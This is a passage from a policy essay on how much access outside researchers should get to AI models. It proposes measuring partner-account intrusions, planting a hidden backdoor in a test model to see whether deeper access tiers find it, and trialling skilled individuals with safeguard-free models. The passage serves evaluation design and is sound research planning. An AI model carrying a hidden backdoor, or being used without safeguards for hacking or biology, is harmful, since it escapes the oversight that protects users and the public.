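Developers could show how often hosted access goes wrong by publishing how many partner accounts intruders have used, how long each intrusion lasted and how the rate compares with the rates for employees and customers. The case for shrinking vetted researchers' access would be much stronger if they caused more breaches per person than customers do. If they caused hardly any, it would be hard to justify removing their access while thousands of customers kept theirs.

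Another open question is how much more evaluators find with deeper access. A company could hide a known flaw in a test model, such as a backdoor, and give separate teams AL1, AL2 and AL3 access without telling them what to look for. If the AL3 teams found the flaw far more often, companies would have a strong reason to offer that access for their most dangerous models. If all the teams did equally well, deeper access would be hard to justify, since it takes staff time and reveals more secrets. The company could include an academic team with its own methods, to see whether it finds things professional evaluators miss.

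People also disagree about whether one person using a model without safeguards could cause a catastrophe. Controlled trials could compare what one skilled person and a group achieve in hacking or biology with a helpful-only model. If individuals did well, that would weaken the argument that a few trusted users add little risk, and would support monitoring each researcher more closely.

Who should decide is harder to settle with evidence, because it depends partly on whom the public should trust. Companies could still help by publishing anonymised summaries of the research requests they turn down, with their reasons, so that an outside panel could judge the same requests independently. Frequent disagreement would support Toh and Jain's view that somebody other than the developer should decide, while close agreement would suggest that published rules of the kind Kembery and Reed propose might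 be enough.
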